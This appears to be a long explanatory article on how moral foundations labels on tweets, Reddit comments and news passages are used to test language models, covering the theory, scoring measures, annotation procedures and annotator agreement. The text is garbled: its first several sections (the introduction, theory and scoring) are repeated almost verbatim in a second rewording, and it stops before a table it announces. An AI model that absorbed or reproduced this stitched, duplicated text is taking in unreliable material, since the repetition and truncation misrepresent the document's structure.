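# Moral foundations labels on online text as a test of machine moral understanding

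## What does it mean to test a machine's moral understanding with labelled text?

Moral foundations labels record which moral concerns human readers found in tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Psychologists and computer scientists collected them to study how people talk about right and wrong. AI researchers now also use them to test language models, by asking a model to label the same texts and counting how often its labels match the human ones.

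Suppose a post reads, "The council knew the water was filthy all summer and let our kids drink it." The researcher wants five yes-or-no answers from the model, one for each kind of moral concern the post might express. The post clearly expresses a concern with care, since it is about children coming to harm. It probably expresses a concern with fairness, because the council hid what it knew, and perhaps one with authority, if officials who fail in their duties count. "Filthy" suggests sanctity, the concern with purity and degradation, though the writer may only mean that the water had bacteria in it. The post doesn't seem to express a concern with loyalty. A program then compares the model's five answers with those of human annotators, and neither the model nor the annotators are asked whether the council did wrong.

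### The theory behind the labels

The five concerns come from moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The theory began with a 2004 essay by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, which Haidt describes as an attempt to specify the innate psychological systems on which cultures build their many virtues and institutions. The labelling projects cite a fuller statement, *Moral Foundations Theory* by Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013). Graham and colleagues set out to determine where morality comes from, why moral judgments are so similar across cultures yet sometimes so different, and whether morality is one thing or many.

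Their answer has four parts. People are born with a first draft of a moral mind. The culture they grow up in edits that draft. Moral judgments mostly arrive as fast intuitions. And morality has several roots, which in the classic version number five:

| Foundation | Virtue pole | Vice pole | What the concern is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care | harm | protecting others and sparing them pain |
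| Fairness | fairness | cheating | justice, rights and give-and-take |
| Loyalty | loyalty | betrayal | standing by one's own group |
| Authority | authority | subversion | respect for legitimate rank and for tradition |
| Sanctity (some corpora call it purity) | sanctity | degradation | keeping the body and sacred things from contamination |

The two poles of a foundation often appear separately. A tweet can condemn cruelty without praising kindness, for example. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all ten poles in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), with an eleventh label for tweets without moral content. Studies that test language models usually merge each pair and ask about five foundations.

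Later versions of the list add liberty or split fairness into equality and proportionality, and critics dispute whether the foundations correspond to anything real. Machine tests still usually use the classic five, largely because the three main corpora (one of tweets, one of Reddit comments, one of news passages) share them.

Moral foundations theory describes how people moralise. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, classes it under descriptive ethics, which studies how people sort things into right and wrong. Normative ethics, by contrast, asks what makes an act right. A label therefore shows what kind of moral appeal a text makes, but not whether the appeal is a good one. "Lockdown is killing old people with loneliness" and "Ending lockdown will kill old people" make opposite demands, but both express care.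 A bigot's rant about defilement and a prayer both express sanctity.

### From studying people to grading machines

Hoover and colleagues built the Twitter corpus because moral language seemed to be associated with people's behaviour. One team had already used the labels on tweets from the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death to predict violent protest from moral rhetoric online. Another had used the Hurricane Sandy tweets to study how moral framing relates to charitable donation. Political polarisation was among the problems that guided the choice of topics. Researchers doing this kind of work use a program trained on the labels as a measuring instrument, because nobody can read millions of tweets by hand, and they do not ask what the program understands.

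That use continues in *Less Is Moral* (2026), where Fu and Rizoiu trained a classifier partly on the three corpora and ran it on tweets about COVID-19 to test whether people endorse posts whose moral framing matches their own.

The second use began with general-purpose language models, which can attempt the labelling from a written instruction, without training on the corpus. A model's score then seems to measure the model itself. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and several other models on Reddit comments, and subtitled the paper "A comprehensive assessment of moral abilities".

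Published results conflict on how good those abilities are. Skorski and Landowska (2025) reported in *Beyond Human Judgment* that leading models typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators. Earlier that year, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, they had reported that prompted models miss much of the moral content that annotators marked and perform worse than smaller models trained on the corpora. Both studies tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In newer work by Fu and Rizoiu, a trained classifier outperformed both of the prompted systems used for comparison on all three corpora.

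### How the scoring works

Researchers score a human or machine labeller against an answer key, a single set of labels that they derive from several annotators' labels by some rule. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are labelled as expressing care in the key, and a model gives that label to 25 of the same 100.

| | Care, according to the key | No care, according to the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks care | 15 | 10 | 25 |
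| Model does not mark care | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Six measures come out of these four inner numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | share of the key's care posts that the model misses | 5 / 20 = 25% |
| False positive rate | share of the key's other posts that the model marks anyway | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| Recall | share of the key's care posts that the model finds | 15 / 20 = 75% |
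| Precision | share of the model's marks that the key confirms | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of positives found and the share of negatives left unmarked | (75% + 87.5%) / 2 ≈ 81% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts on which model and key agree, is 85% here, but it is a poor measure when a label is uncommon. A model that never applied the care label would agree with the key on 80 out of 100 posts while missing every post the key labels as care. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

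F1 can also mislead, because it falls when positives become rarer even if the model's error rates stay the same. If only 4 of the 100 posts are positive, a model that still misses 25% of positives and wrongly marks 12.5% of negatives finds 3 of the 4 and wrongly marks 12 of the other 96. Precision drops to 20% and F1 to about 0.32, while balanced accuracy stays at 81%. Labels this rare are normal in these corpora. Among the 4,424 tweets that Hoover and colleagues took from the All Lives Matter debate, a majority of annotators saw the virtue pole of sanctity in 81, which is under 2%. So a low F1 on sanctity beside a high one on care may reflect how often people write about sanctity more than how well the model recognises it.

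"False" here means only that the model's label disagrees with the annotators' labels. If the annotators did not mark sanctity for the word "filthy" in the post about the council and the model did, this counts as a false positive, even if many readers would agree with the model.

The same point explains how a model can score higher than people at labelling moral content. Bulla and colleagues took a set of Reddit comments about everyday life and scored each annotator against a key made from the other annotators' labels. The annotators' average F1, weighted by how much each had labelled, was 0.59. GPT-4, under the better of two prompts, reached 0.66 against the same keys. Bulla and colleagues argue that the key is a kind of average, and that the model's answers are closer to the average person's judgment than a single annotator's are. That seems right to me as far as the arithmetic goes, and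 it makes "better than humans" a much more modest claim than it first appears.

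## What does it mean to test a machine's moral understanding with labelled text?

Moral foundations labels record which moral concerns human readers found in a tweet, Reddit comment or news passage. Psychologists and computer scientists collected them to study how people talk about right and wrong. AI researchers now also use them to test language models. They have a model label the same texts and count how often its labels match the readers'.

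Suppose a post reads, "The council knew the water was filthy all summer and let our kids drink it." The model has to answer yes or no to whether the post expresses each of five kinds of moral concern. The post clearly expresses a concern with care, since it is about children coming to harm. It probably expresses a concern with fairness, because the council hid what it knew, and perhaps one with authority, if officials who fail in their duties count. The word "filthy" suggests sanctity, the concern with purity and degradation, though the writer may only mean that the water had bacteria in it. The post does not seem to express a concern with loyalty. A program then compares the model's five answers with those of human annotators, none of whom are asked whether the council did wrong, and neither is the model.

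### The theory behind the labels

The five concerns come from moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The theory began with a 2004 essay by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. Haidt describes the essay as an attempt to specify the innate psychological systems on which cultures build their many virtues and institutions. *Moral Foundations Theory*, by Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), is the fuller statement that the labelling projects cite. They asked where morality comes from, why moral judgments are so similar across cultures yet sometimes so different, and whether morality is one thing or many.

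Their answer has four parts. People come into the world with a first draft of a moral mind. The culture they grow up in edits that draft. Moral judgments mostly arrive as fast intuitions. And morality has several roots, which in the classic version number five:

| Foundation | Virtue pole | Vice pole | What the concern is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care | harm | protecting others and sparing them pain |
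| Fairness | fairness | cheating | justice, rights and give-and-take |
| Loyalty | loyalty | betrayal | standing by one's own group |
| Authority | authority | subversion | respect for legitimate rank and for tradition |
| Sanctity (some corpora call it purity) | sanctity | degradation | keeping the body and sacred things from contamination |

A tweet often expresses only one pole of a foundation, for example by condemning cruelty without praising kindness. For that reason, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), gave their annotators a separate label for each of the ten poles and an eleventh for tweets without moral content. Studies that test language models usually merge each pair again and ask about five foundations.

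Later versions of moral foundations theory add liberty or split fairness into equality and proportionality, and critics dispute whether the foundations correspond to anything real. Machine tests still usually use the classic five, largely because those are the foundations that the three main corpora (one of tweets, one of Reddit comments and one of news passages) have in common.

Moral foundations theory describes how people moralise. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of datasets, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues class it under descriptive ethics, which studies how people in fact sort things into right and wrong, rather than normative ethics, which asks what makes an act right. A label therefore records the kind of moral appeal a text makes, not whether the appeal is any good. "Lockdown is killing old people with loneliness" and "Ending lockdown will kill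 old people" make opposite demands, but both express care. Similarly, a bigot's rant about defilement and a prayer both express sanctity.

### From studying people to grading machines

Hoover and colleagues built the Twitter corpus because moral language seemed to be related to behaviour. One team had already used the labelled tweets from the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death to predict violent protest from moral rhetoric online. Another had used the Hurricane Sandy tweets to study how moral framing relates to charitable donation. Political polarisation was among the problems that guided the choice of topics for the corpus. Researchers doing this kind of work use a program trained on the labels to measure moral language in millions of tweets, which nobody could read by hand, and they don't ask what the program understands.

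That use continues in *Less Is Moral*. Fu and Rizoiu (2026) trained a classifier partly on the three corpora, then ran it on tweets about COVID-19 to study how the moral framing of posts relates to who endorses them.

The second use arrived with general-purpose language models, which can attempt the labelling from a written instruction, without training on the corpus. Their scores therefore start to look like a measure of their own abilities. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, subtitled "A comprehensive assessment of moral abilities", Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other models on Reddit comments.

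Researchers disagree about how good those abilities are. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) report that leading models typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators. Earlier that year, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, the same pair had found that prompted models missed much of the moral content that annotators marked and did worse than smaller models trained on the corpora. Both studies tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In newer work, Fu and Rizoiu's trained classifier also beat the two prompted systems they compared it with on all three corpora.

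### How the scoring works

Researchers score a human or machine labeller against an answer key, a single set of labels that they derive from several annotators' labels by some rule. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are labelled as expressing care in the key, and a model marks 25 of the 100 as expressing care.

| | Care, according to the key | No care, according to the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks care | 15 | 10 | 25 |
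| Model does not mark care | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Six measures come out of the four inner numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | share of the key's care posts that the model misses | 5 / 20 = 25% |
| False positive rate | share of the key's other posts that the model marks anyway | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| Recall | share of the key's care posts that the model finds | 15 / 20 = 75% |
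| Precision | share of the model's marks that the key confirms | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of positives found and the share of negatives left unmarked | (75% + 87.5%) / 2 ≈ 81% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts where the model's label matches the key, is 85% here, but it is a poor guide when a label is uncommon. A model that never applied the care label would match the key on 80 posts out of 100 and would miss every post labelled care. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

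F1 can also mislead, because it falls when positives become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If the model still misses 25% of the positives and wrongly marks 12.5% of the negatives, but only 4 of the 100 posts are positive, it finds 3 of the 4 and wrongly marks 12 of the other 96. Precision drops to 20% and F1 to about 0.32, while balanced accuracy stays at 81%. Labels this rare are common in the corpora. Of the 4,424 tweets that Hoover and colleagues took from the All Lives Matter debate, only 81, or under 2%, were labelled with the virtue pole of sanctity by a majority vote of the annotators. So a low F1 on sanctity beside a high one on care may have more to do with how seldom people write about sanctity than with what the model can recognise.

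"False" here means only that the model's label differs from the annotators' labels. If the model marks sanctity in the post about the council because of the word "filthy", and the annotators did not, that counts as a false positive, even if many readers would agree with the model's label.

The dependence on a key also explains how a machine can outscore people at judging what other people write. Bulla and colleagues took Reddit comments about everyday life and scored each annotator against a key made from the other annotators' labels. The annotators had a weighted average F1 of 0.59, while GPT-4, under the better of two prompts, reached 0.66 against the same keys. Bulla and colleagues suggest that the key is a kind of average, and that the model's answers are closer to it than a typical annotator's are. If so, the claim that GPT-4 did better than humans is much more modest than it first appears.

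### What the score is a score of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. An examiner can mark a vocabulary quiz correctly and still learn little about whether the candidate writes well, so the quiz has low construct validity when someone uses it to measure writing.

Researchers have interpreted scores on moral foundations labels very differently. Hoover and colleagues reported that a simple classifier using word counts from a moral dictionary reached an F1 of 0.61 at telling moral tweets from the rest, while a neural network reached 0.80. They presented both only as baselines for measuring moral sentiment. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,000 tweets in four languages. F1 scores for the moral categories often fell below 0.35, and the researchers concluded that current models have a limited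 capacity to internalise and reflect human moral reasoning. That is a lot to conclude from such scores, especially because a single annotator per language supplied the labels for English, Italian and Persian, so a model could score badly in those languages by disagreeing with one person.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled what the ability is. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* traces conflicting conclusions about models to benchmarks that each define moral competence in their own way. For Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, it is the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which no labelling exercise could show by itself. "Moral understanding" is looser still. It can mean at least four abilities, and the post about the council helps to tell them apart:

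- Noticing that a text is moral at all. A model with this ability separates the post from "Water off on Mill Road until noon."
- Naming the concern. The model identifies care, and perhaps fairness or sanctity.
- Judging who is right. Did the council do wrong? The answer might change if its only warning was one lab result that it had good grounds to doubt.
- Giving good reasons. A model might condemn the council because officials could have shut off the supply and didn't, or merely because the post sounds angry.

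A reader can notice that a message is moral without being able to name the foundation it expresses. The coding guide that Hoover and colleagues wrote for annotators discusses a message that calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. Anyone can see that the message is moral, but a secular liberal might mean an injustice to women, which is a matter of fairness, while a conservative Christian might mean a violation of sanctity. Naming the foundation also takes some knowledge of how the theory sorts cases. The guide puts betraying one's group under loyalty and betraying one's role under authority, a distinction that a decent and perceptive person who had never read Haidt could easily miss. On Bulla and colleagues' Reddit comments, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.81 at noticing moral content and 0.55 at naming the foundation, though the rarity of some foundations probably accounts for part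 of that gap.

A right verdict can also rest on poor reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore collects both final judgments and the considerations behind them from people and models. It uses the majority's judgment as a practical point of comparison without treating it as moral truth. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site.

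Foundation labels directly test only noticing and naming. Clausen and colleagues exclude this kind of classification from their survey of moral judgment, and Bulla and colleagues distinguish their own work from studies in which models evaluate actions. Trager and colleagues come closer to capturing reasons, since their annotators also highlighted the words that supported each label. A highlighted "filthy" is evidence that the post expresses sanctity, but it doesn't give a reason to blame the council.

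Labelling text also doesn't show what a model itself values. *MOSAIC* (2026) criticises current evaluations, including Bulla and colleagues', for relying on moral foundations theory and neglecting ethical reasoning, and it describes the theory as measuring how far someone endorses each foundation. The criticism about reasoning is fair, but Bulla and colleagues tested whether models could identify the foundations a comment expressed, not whether the models endorsed them, and a model can recognise an appeal to sanctity without sharing it.

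## How were the labels made?

The labels come from three projects, one for each corpus. Only the news corpus was crowdsourced, though people often describe all three that way. Trained undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets and the Reddit comments, with so few students that one student's habits could affect thousands of labels.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on all three corpora in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. Their summary table swaps the annotator counts for two of the corpora, listing 854 for Twitter and 13 for news, but their appendix lists them correctly.

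| | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus | News corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | tweets on seven topics | comments from 12 subreddits | articles from ten news outlets |
| Annotators | 13 undergraduates | five undergraduates, out of 27 who trained | 854 people recruited online, of whom 557 finished |
| Annotators per text | at least three | at least three | at least seven for most articles |
| Task | mark every virtue or vice that the tweet expresses, or mark it nonmoral | mark every foundation that the comment expresses, or thin morality | highlight the passages that reflect one assigned foundation |
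| Reported size | 35,108 tweets | 16,123 comments | 1,010 articles with 73,001 highlights |

Smaller collections exist too. In *Classification of Moral Foundations in Microblog Political Discourse*, Johnson and Goldwasser (2018) had already labelled politicians' tweets and written their own annotation guidelines. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) lists others, including 4,498 Facebook comments about COVID-19 vaccination.

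### Finding texts with moral content

Most tweets in a random sample would contain no moral language. Hoover and colleagues therefore chose topics that people were likely to moralise about and that were popular enough to supply thousands of tweets. They chose Black Lives Matter for its link to the political left, All Lives Matter for its link to the right, the 2016 presidential election for its links to both, and Hurricane Sandy because it was linked to neither. For the other three topics, the Baltimore protests, #MeToo and hate speech, they reused tweets that other researchers had collected.

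Some of these topic names describe their tweets only loosely. The Hurricane Sandy tweets carry a hashtag about the storm, but the election tweets come from people who followed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or one of three newspapers, so those tweets could in principle be about anything.

Even on these topics, too few tweets were moral for random sampling to work well, so Hoover and colleagues used a program to pick most of them by word similarity. Programs of this kind rely on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that put words close together if people use them in similar contexts. The selection had four steps:

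1. For each of the ten virtues and vices, average the embeddings of a few typical words. The result is a single point that stands for, say, degradation.
2. Average the embeddings of the words in a tweet.
3. Score the tweet by how close its average is to each of the ten points.
4. For each topic, take the 500 tweets with the highest score for each virtue and vice, plus 500 whose scores are near the average.

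If the post about the council and its filthy water had been a tweet, "filthy" would have moved it closer to degradation, even if that exact word was not on the list. "Council" and "summer" would have weakened the effect.

The procedure gives at most 5,500 tweets per topic, and fewer once the researchers remove tweets that scored highly on several lists. (The Baltimore set has 5,593, so they can't have followed the procedure exactly every time.) The researchers therefore made ten in every eleven selections because a tweet's words resembled moral words. The student annotators often disagreed with the program about these tweets. By Hoover and colleagues' counts, at least half of the annotators called the tweet nonmoral for about 47% of tweets. The figure was about 90% for the hate speech set and under 20% for the Hurricane Sandy set.

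The Reddit team used the same kind of score and took about half of its comments from the top 5%. The news team dropped any article that contained no words from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of nearly 600 words. Selecting texts this way saved a great deal of reading, but it means these corpora can't be used to work out how common moral language is on Twitter, on Reddit or in the news. It may also affect how well a model can do from vocabulary alone.

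### The Twitter coding guide

The 13 students attended repeated training sessions on the foundations. Early on, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. Hoover and colleagues did not want to press them too hard to agree, because they thought people really differ in what they find moral. They asked the students to be consistent, but also to use their own judgment instead of shortcuts that would raise agreement.

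The number of students who labelled each tweet varies by topic. Three labelled each Hurricane Sandy tweet, while five labelled most of the Black Lives Matter tweets, so one student's opinion carries more weight on some topics than others.

Hoover and colleagues published their coding guide in full. Annotators take each text through four steps:

1. Decide whether the text seems to have moral content. If it does not, mark it nonmoral.
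2. Choose the foundation that it seems most associated with.
3. Add any other foundations that it seems associated with.
4. Note anything unusual, for example that the text is in another language, looks fake or appears many times.

The final labels do not record which foundation was dominant. Hoover and colleagues sometimes asked annotators to separate the dominant foundation from secondary ones, but the annotators agreed far less about which foundation was dominant than about which ones were present.

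To help with the second and third steps, the guide has a short list of anchor words for each pole:

| Foundation | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care | save, defend, protect, compassion | harm, war, kill, suffer |
| Fairness | fair, equal, justice, honesty | unfair, unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | solidarity, nation, family, support | betray (one's group), abandon, rebel (against one's group) |
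| Authority | duty, law, obligation, order | rebel (against authority), chaos, disorder, betray (one's role) |
| Sanctity | sacred, preserve, pure, serenity | dirty, repulsive, disgusting, revolting |

Several of these are everyday words. Hoover and colleagues offer the list only as a starting point, so a student who marked loyalty wherever "family" or "support" appeared would be misusing it.

An annotator who followed these steps could defend four labels for the post about the council. Harm would come from the second step, and cheating, subversion and degradation from the third. Degradation would apply because "filthy" is close to the anchor word "dirty".

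Hoover and colleagues let annotators apply more than one label to a post, but ask them to be somewhat conservative so that they don't inflate how often a moral concern seems to occur. For example, prayer may be relevant to sanctity, and also to care if someone is praying for another person's well-being. I'd guess that a student who followed this advice would give the post about the council two labels rather than four.

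Under the guide, annotators should also rely mainly on explicit signals in the text and infer the writer's intent only when they have a strong case for doing so. Hoover and colleagues worry that the annotators' own cultural biases would otherwise add noise to the labels.

Reading too literally also causes problems. Hoover and colleagues give the example "OMG I am going to MURDER THAT DOG, it is just TOO CUTE", which refers explicitly to harm even though the writer obviously likes the dog. They compare this with someone who writes that a man they hate deserves to be murdered, and they doubt that the two texts should get the same label. They don't give a rule for telling such cases apart, so annotators have to use what they know about how people talk.

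The guide's sample spreadsheet has one completed row, which labels the text "Cause I want to be anarchy, Its the only way to be" as subversion. The person who posted this Sex Pistols lyric may have been an anarchist or may just have been listening to the record, but an annotator who goes by explicit signals would give it the same label either way.

The steps also have no option for a text that is moral but doesn't express any particular foundation. "This is so wrong" has moral content, so the annotator must choose a foundation in the second step with nothing to base the choice on.

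Language models usually get much less detailed instructions than the students did. Skorski and Landowska told the model that it was an expert in moral psychology and should mark a foundation as true if the text expressed moral values from it. Their prompt contains no advice about restraint or explicit signals. If a model marks more foundations than the students did, some of the difference may come from the instructions.

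### What changed in the Reddit corpus

The Reddit team took English comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), grouped into US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. They trained 27 undergraduates as annotators for two months and kept five. The comments gave annotators more text to judge than tweets did. Nguyen and colleagues counted an average of about 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comment and 19 per tweet.

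The team also split the fairness label into equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers people getting what their effort or talent deserves. Complaining that nurses earn too little for such hard work is an appeal to proportionality, while complaining that rich patients get better treatment is an appeal to equality. The two can conflict, and a single fairness label hides the disagreement. For instance, paying every employee the same bonus is equal, but it isn't proportional if some of them did most of the work.

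Annotators used another new label, thin morality, for comments such as "This is so wrong", which express a moral judgment that fits none of the listed foundations. They also marked whether the moral concern was explicit or implicit.

Much of this detail disappears when researchers turn the labels into tests. Nguyen and colleagues merged equality and proportionality back into fairness, and they counted thin morality as a "no" for all five foundations. As a result, a comment that every annotator considered moral can enter the answer key as five negatives, the same as a comment with no moral content.

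The original labels are still available to anyone who wants to use them differently. *Dataset Card for MFRC* lists fields for the annotator, the annotation and a confidence rating. The Twitter files also keep each student's labels separate. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a tweet claiming that someone is engineering a race war in America. Two students marked it as harm, and a third marked it as care and fairness.

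### The news annotators answered a different question

The news team wanted to build a dictionary that scores words for their moral associations, and they doubted that trained experts were the best people to supply the labels. They thought moral judgments are mostly quick gut reactions, so long training and careful deliberation interfere with them, and a large, varied crowd better shows what ordinary readers notice. They cited six earlier annotation studies in which extensive training had not made moral labels more reliable. But Hoover and colleagues thought that labelling moral language takes considerable expertise and training.

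The articles came from ten outlets, ranging from Breitbart to The Huffington Post, and most were about politics. The team recruited 854 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and tried to match the US population on gender and political affiliation. After a short online training on the basics of the theory, the team asked each person to read 20 articles, 15 chosen at random and five that were the same for everyone. For each article, the software assigned them one foundation at random, and they highlighted the parts of the text they thought reflected it.

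The students labelling tweets had to decide whether each tweet was moral at all and, if so, which of ten labels applied, whereas the news readers already knew which foundation to look for and only had to find it.

If the sentence about the council appeared in a long article about the town's water supply, a reader assigned the care foundation would probably highlight it, perhaps along with the whole paragraph around it. A reader assigned sanctity might highlight it because of the word "filthy", especially if nothing else in the article fit sanctity better. A reader assigned loyalty would probably skip it, and would have no way to record that it is about harm to children.

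The label frequencies suggest that telling annotators which foundation to look for affected what they found. Nguyen and colleagues split the articles into sentences and applied the inclusive rule, which counts a label if even one annotator marked it. Authority, care, fairness and loyalty each appeared in between 24% and 25% of the news sentences, and sanctity in 20%. On Reddit, the same rule gave figures from 10% for sanctity to almost 30% for fairness. It is more likely that people told to look for a foundation find a fairly similar amount of it, whichever one it is, than that journalists appeal to four foundations almost equally often. The choice of articles could also have contributed.

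The negatives are even harder to interpret. Skorski and Landowska point out that the news data contain only positive labels, so researchers can't distinguish a passage without moral content from one whose moral content nobody labelled. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving a sentence out of the test for a foundation if nobody had been assigned to label that foundation in the article. But a sentence can still count as negative because a reader missed it. They also counted a sentence as positive if any part of it was highlighted, so a sentence can count as positive only because a reader highlighted it along with a striking sentence next to it.

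These errors matter much less for a dictionary. For each foundation, the news team scored a word by how often readers looking for that foundation highlighted it when they saw it. If readers assigned to care saw the word "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its score for care is 0.8. One careless highlight makes almost no difference to that score, and the team argued that crowd annotations are useful only in the aggregate. Averaging does little to reduce errors in a test that uses individual sentences. Such a test also can't use the readers' labels to separate virtues from vices, because the readers never marked the difference. The team estimated it afterwards with a program that measures how positive or negative a passage sounds.

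### Differences in the definitions

Nguyen and colleagues compared the definitions given to annotators in the three projects and concluded that the definitions were consistent enough to combine the data. I think this is mostly right, but the projects draw the boundaries between foundations differently. The news annotators learned that solidarity is a key concept of fairness, whereas in the Twitter guide it is an anchor word for loyalty. Cheating is the opposite of fairness in the Twitter and news definitions, but the Reddit definition of loyalty lists it as a vice, along with abandonment and treason.

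A text about strikers standing together could reasonably be labeled loyalty in one corpus and fairness in another. A model that gave it either label both times would be marked wrong in one of them, even if that label was a sensible reading of the text.

### Why papers report different sizes

Anyone who compares papers on these corpora will find numbers that don't match:

| | Corpus's own team | Nguyen and colleagues | Skorski and Landowska |
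|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 35,108 | 34,987 | 33,686 |
| Twitter annotators | 13 | 13 (in the appendix) | 23 |
| Reddit comments | 16,123 | 17,886 | 17,885 |
| Reddit annotators | 5 of 27 trained | 27 | 6 |
| News articles | 1,010 | 1,010 | about 8,000 |
| News annotators | 854 | 854 (in the appendix) | 654 |

The best figure for the number of tweets is probably 34,987. Nguyen and colleagues found that many unique tweets in the released files. Hoover and colleagues report a total of 35,108, but their own counts by topic also add up to 34,987.

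The count of 23 Twitter annotators is harder to explain, but it does not look like a misprint. Skorski and Landowska rank each model among the human annotators, and their percentiles for the Twitter corpus go up in steps of one twenty-fourth, as they would if one model were ranked with 23 people. They also report 128,454 annotations, while Hoover and colleagues' figures work out to about 124,700 on a larger number of tweets. Skorski and Landowska most likely used a version of the files that includes annotators the original paper does not count.

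The Reddit counts differ because the release has about 1,760 more comments than the team reported in 2022. The three figures for annotators also differ. The team trained 27 students and kept five, but Skorski and Landowska report six annotators. Their percentiles are consistent with six, but they don't explain where the sixth came from.

In the news corpus, "about 8,000" seems to refer to the 8,276 articles that the team first collected, but people annotated only 1,010 of them. The figure of 654 annotators is probably a typo for 854. Skorski and Landowska report it alongside 73,001 highlights, and *MoVa* (2025), a later study that reuses all three corpora, attributes the same number of highlights to 854 people.

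The number of annotators can matter a lot when researchers rank models against people, whereas adding or removing a few hundred tweets will hardly change a model's score. The Reddit corpus had six student annotators, so a model ranked among them can take only one of seven places, and it gains 14 percentile points by overtaking one student.

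## Do annotators agree enough for there to be a right answer?

A model's score depends on the labels of a few people, often only three per text. If those people rarely agreed, a low score might only mean that the model disagreed with them too. Hoover and colleagues published two measures of agreement for the Twitter corpus, PABAK and kappa, which give opposite impressions for some labels. In the All Lives Matter tweets, for example, agreement on the virtue pole of sanctity looks almost perfect by PABAK (.91) but poor by kappa (.20).

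### Kappa and PABAK

Both measures start from raw agreement, P_o, which is how often two annotators give the same answer about the same text. Raw agreement is misleadingly high for rare labels. Two annotators who each applied such a label to 3% of tweets at random would agree on about 94% of the tweets.

Kappa therefore subtracts P_e, the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

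Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. Hoover and colleagues used Joseph Fleiss's version, which allows more than two annotators. For a yes-or-no label, the agreement expected by chance is P_e = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all answers that are "yes".

For a rare label P_e is close to 1, so a few disagreements pull kappa down a long way. PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) avoids this by replacing P_e with one half, as if "yes" and "no" were equally common:

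PABAK = (P_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2P_o − 1

So for a yes-or-no label, PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale.

Anyone with both figures can work out roughly what the annotators did. For sanctity in the All Lives Matter tweets:

1. PABAK is .91, so P_o = (1 + .91) / 2 = .955. Two annotators gave the same answer 95.5% of the time and different answers 4.5% of the time.
2. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives 1 − P_e = (1 − P_o) / (1 − kappa) = .045 / .80 ≈ .056. Chance alone would have produced about 94.4% agreement.
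3. For a yes-or-no label, 1 − P_e = 2p(1 − p), which makes p about .029. The annotators used the label on roughly 3% of the tweets they read.
4. Either annotator could be the one who said "yes" in a disagreement, so a given annotator marked a tweet that the other left unmarked 2.25% of the time. That leaves about 0.65% where both marked it, and 0.65 / 2.9 is about 22%.

The same result for 2,000 tweets and two typical annotators looks like this:

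| | Second annotator marks sanctity | Second annotator does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks sanctity | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| First annotator does not | 45 | 1,897 | 1,942 |
| Total | 58 | 1,942 | 2,000 |

Hoover and colleagues expected low kappas because moral content is rare, and took the PABAK figures to mean that agreement was reasonably high. Agreement was high on the 1,897 tweets that neither annotator marked. But someone testing whether a machine can find sanctity needs to know whether people find it in the same tweets, and a second annotator confirmed only about one mark in five. Scored against the first annotator's labels, the second would get an F1 of about 0.22 and a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

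PABAK can also rank labels in the wrong order for this purpose. In the same tweets, the virtue pole of care has a PABAK of only .64, far below sanctity's. Its kappa is .25, and by the same calculation, a second annotator confirmed about 35% of care marks. PABAK is lower for care mainly because the annotators used that label on about 14% of tweets, which gave them many more chances to disagree.

### Agreement in the three corpora

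Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for each foundation in all three corpora, with the virtue and vice poles merged. The last two columns of the table give the range of Hoover and colleagues' kappas across the seven Twitter topics. (Their column for the whole corpus repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures in every row, so only the figures for single topics are usable.)

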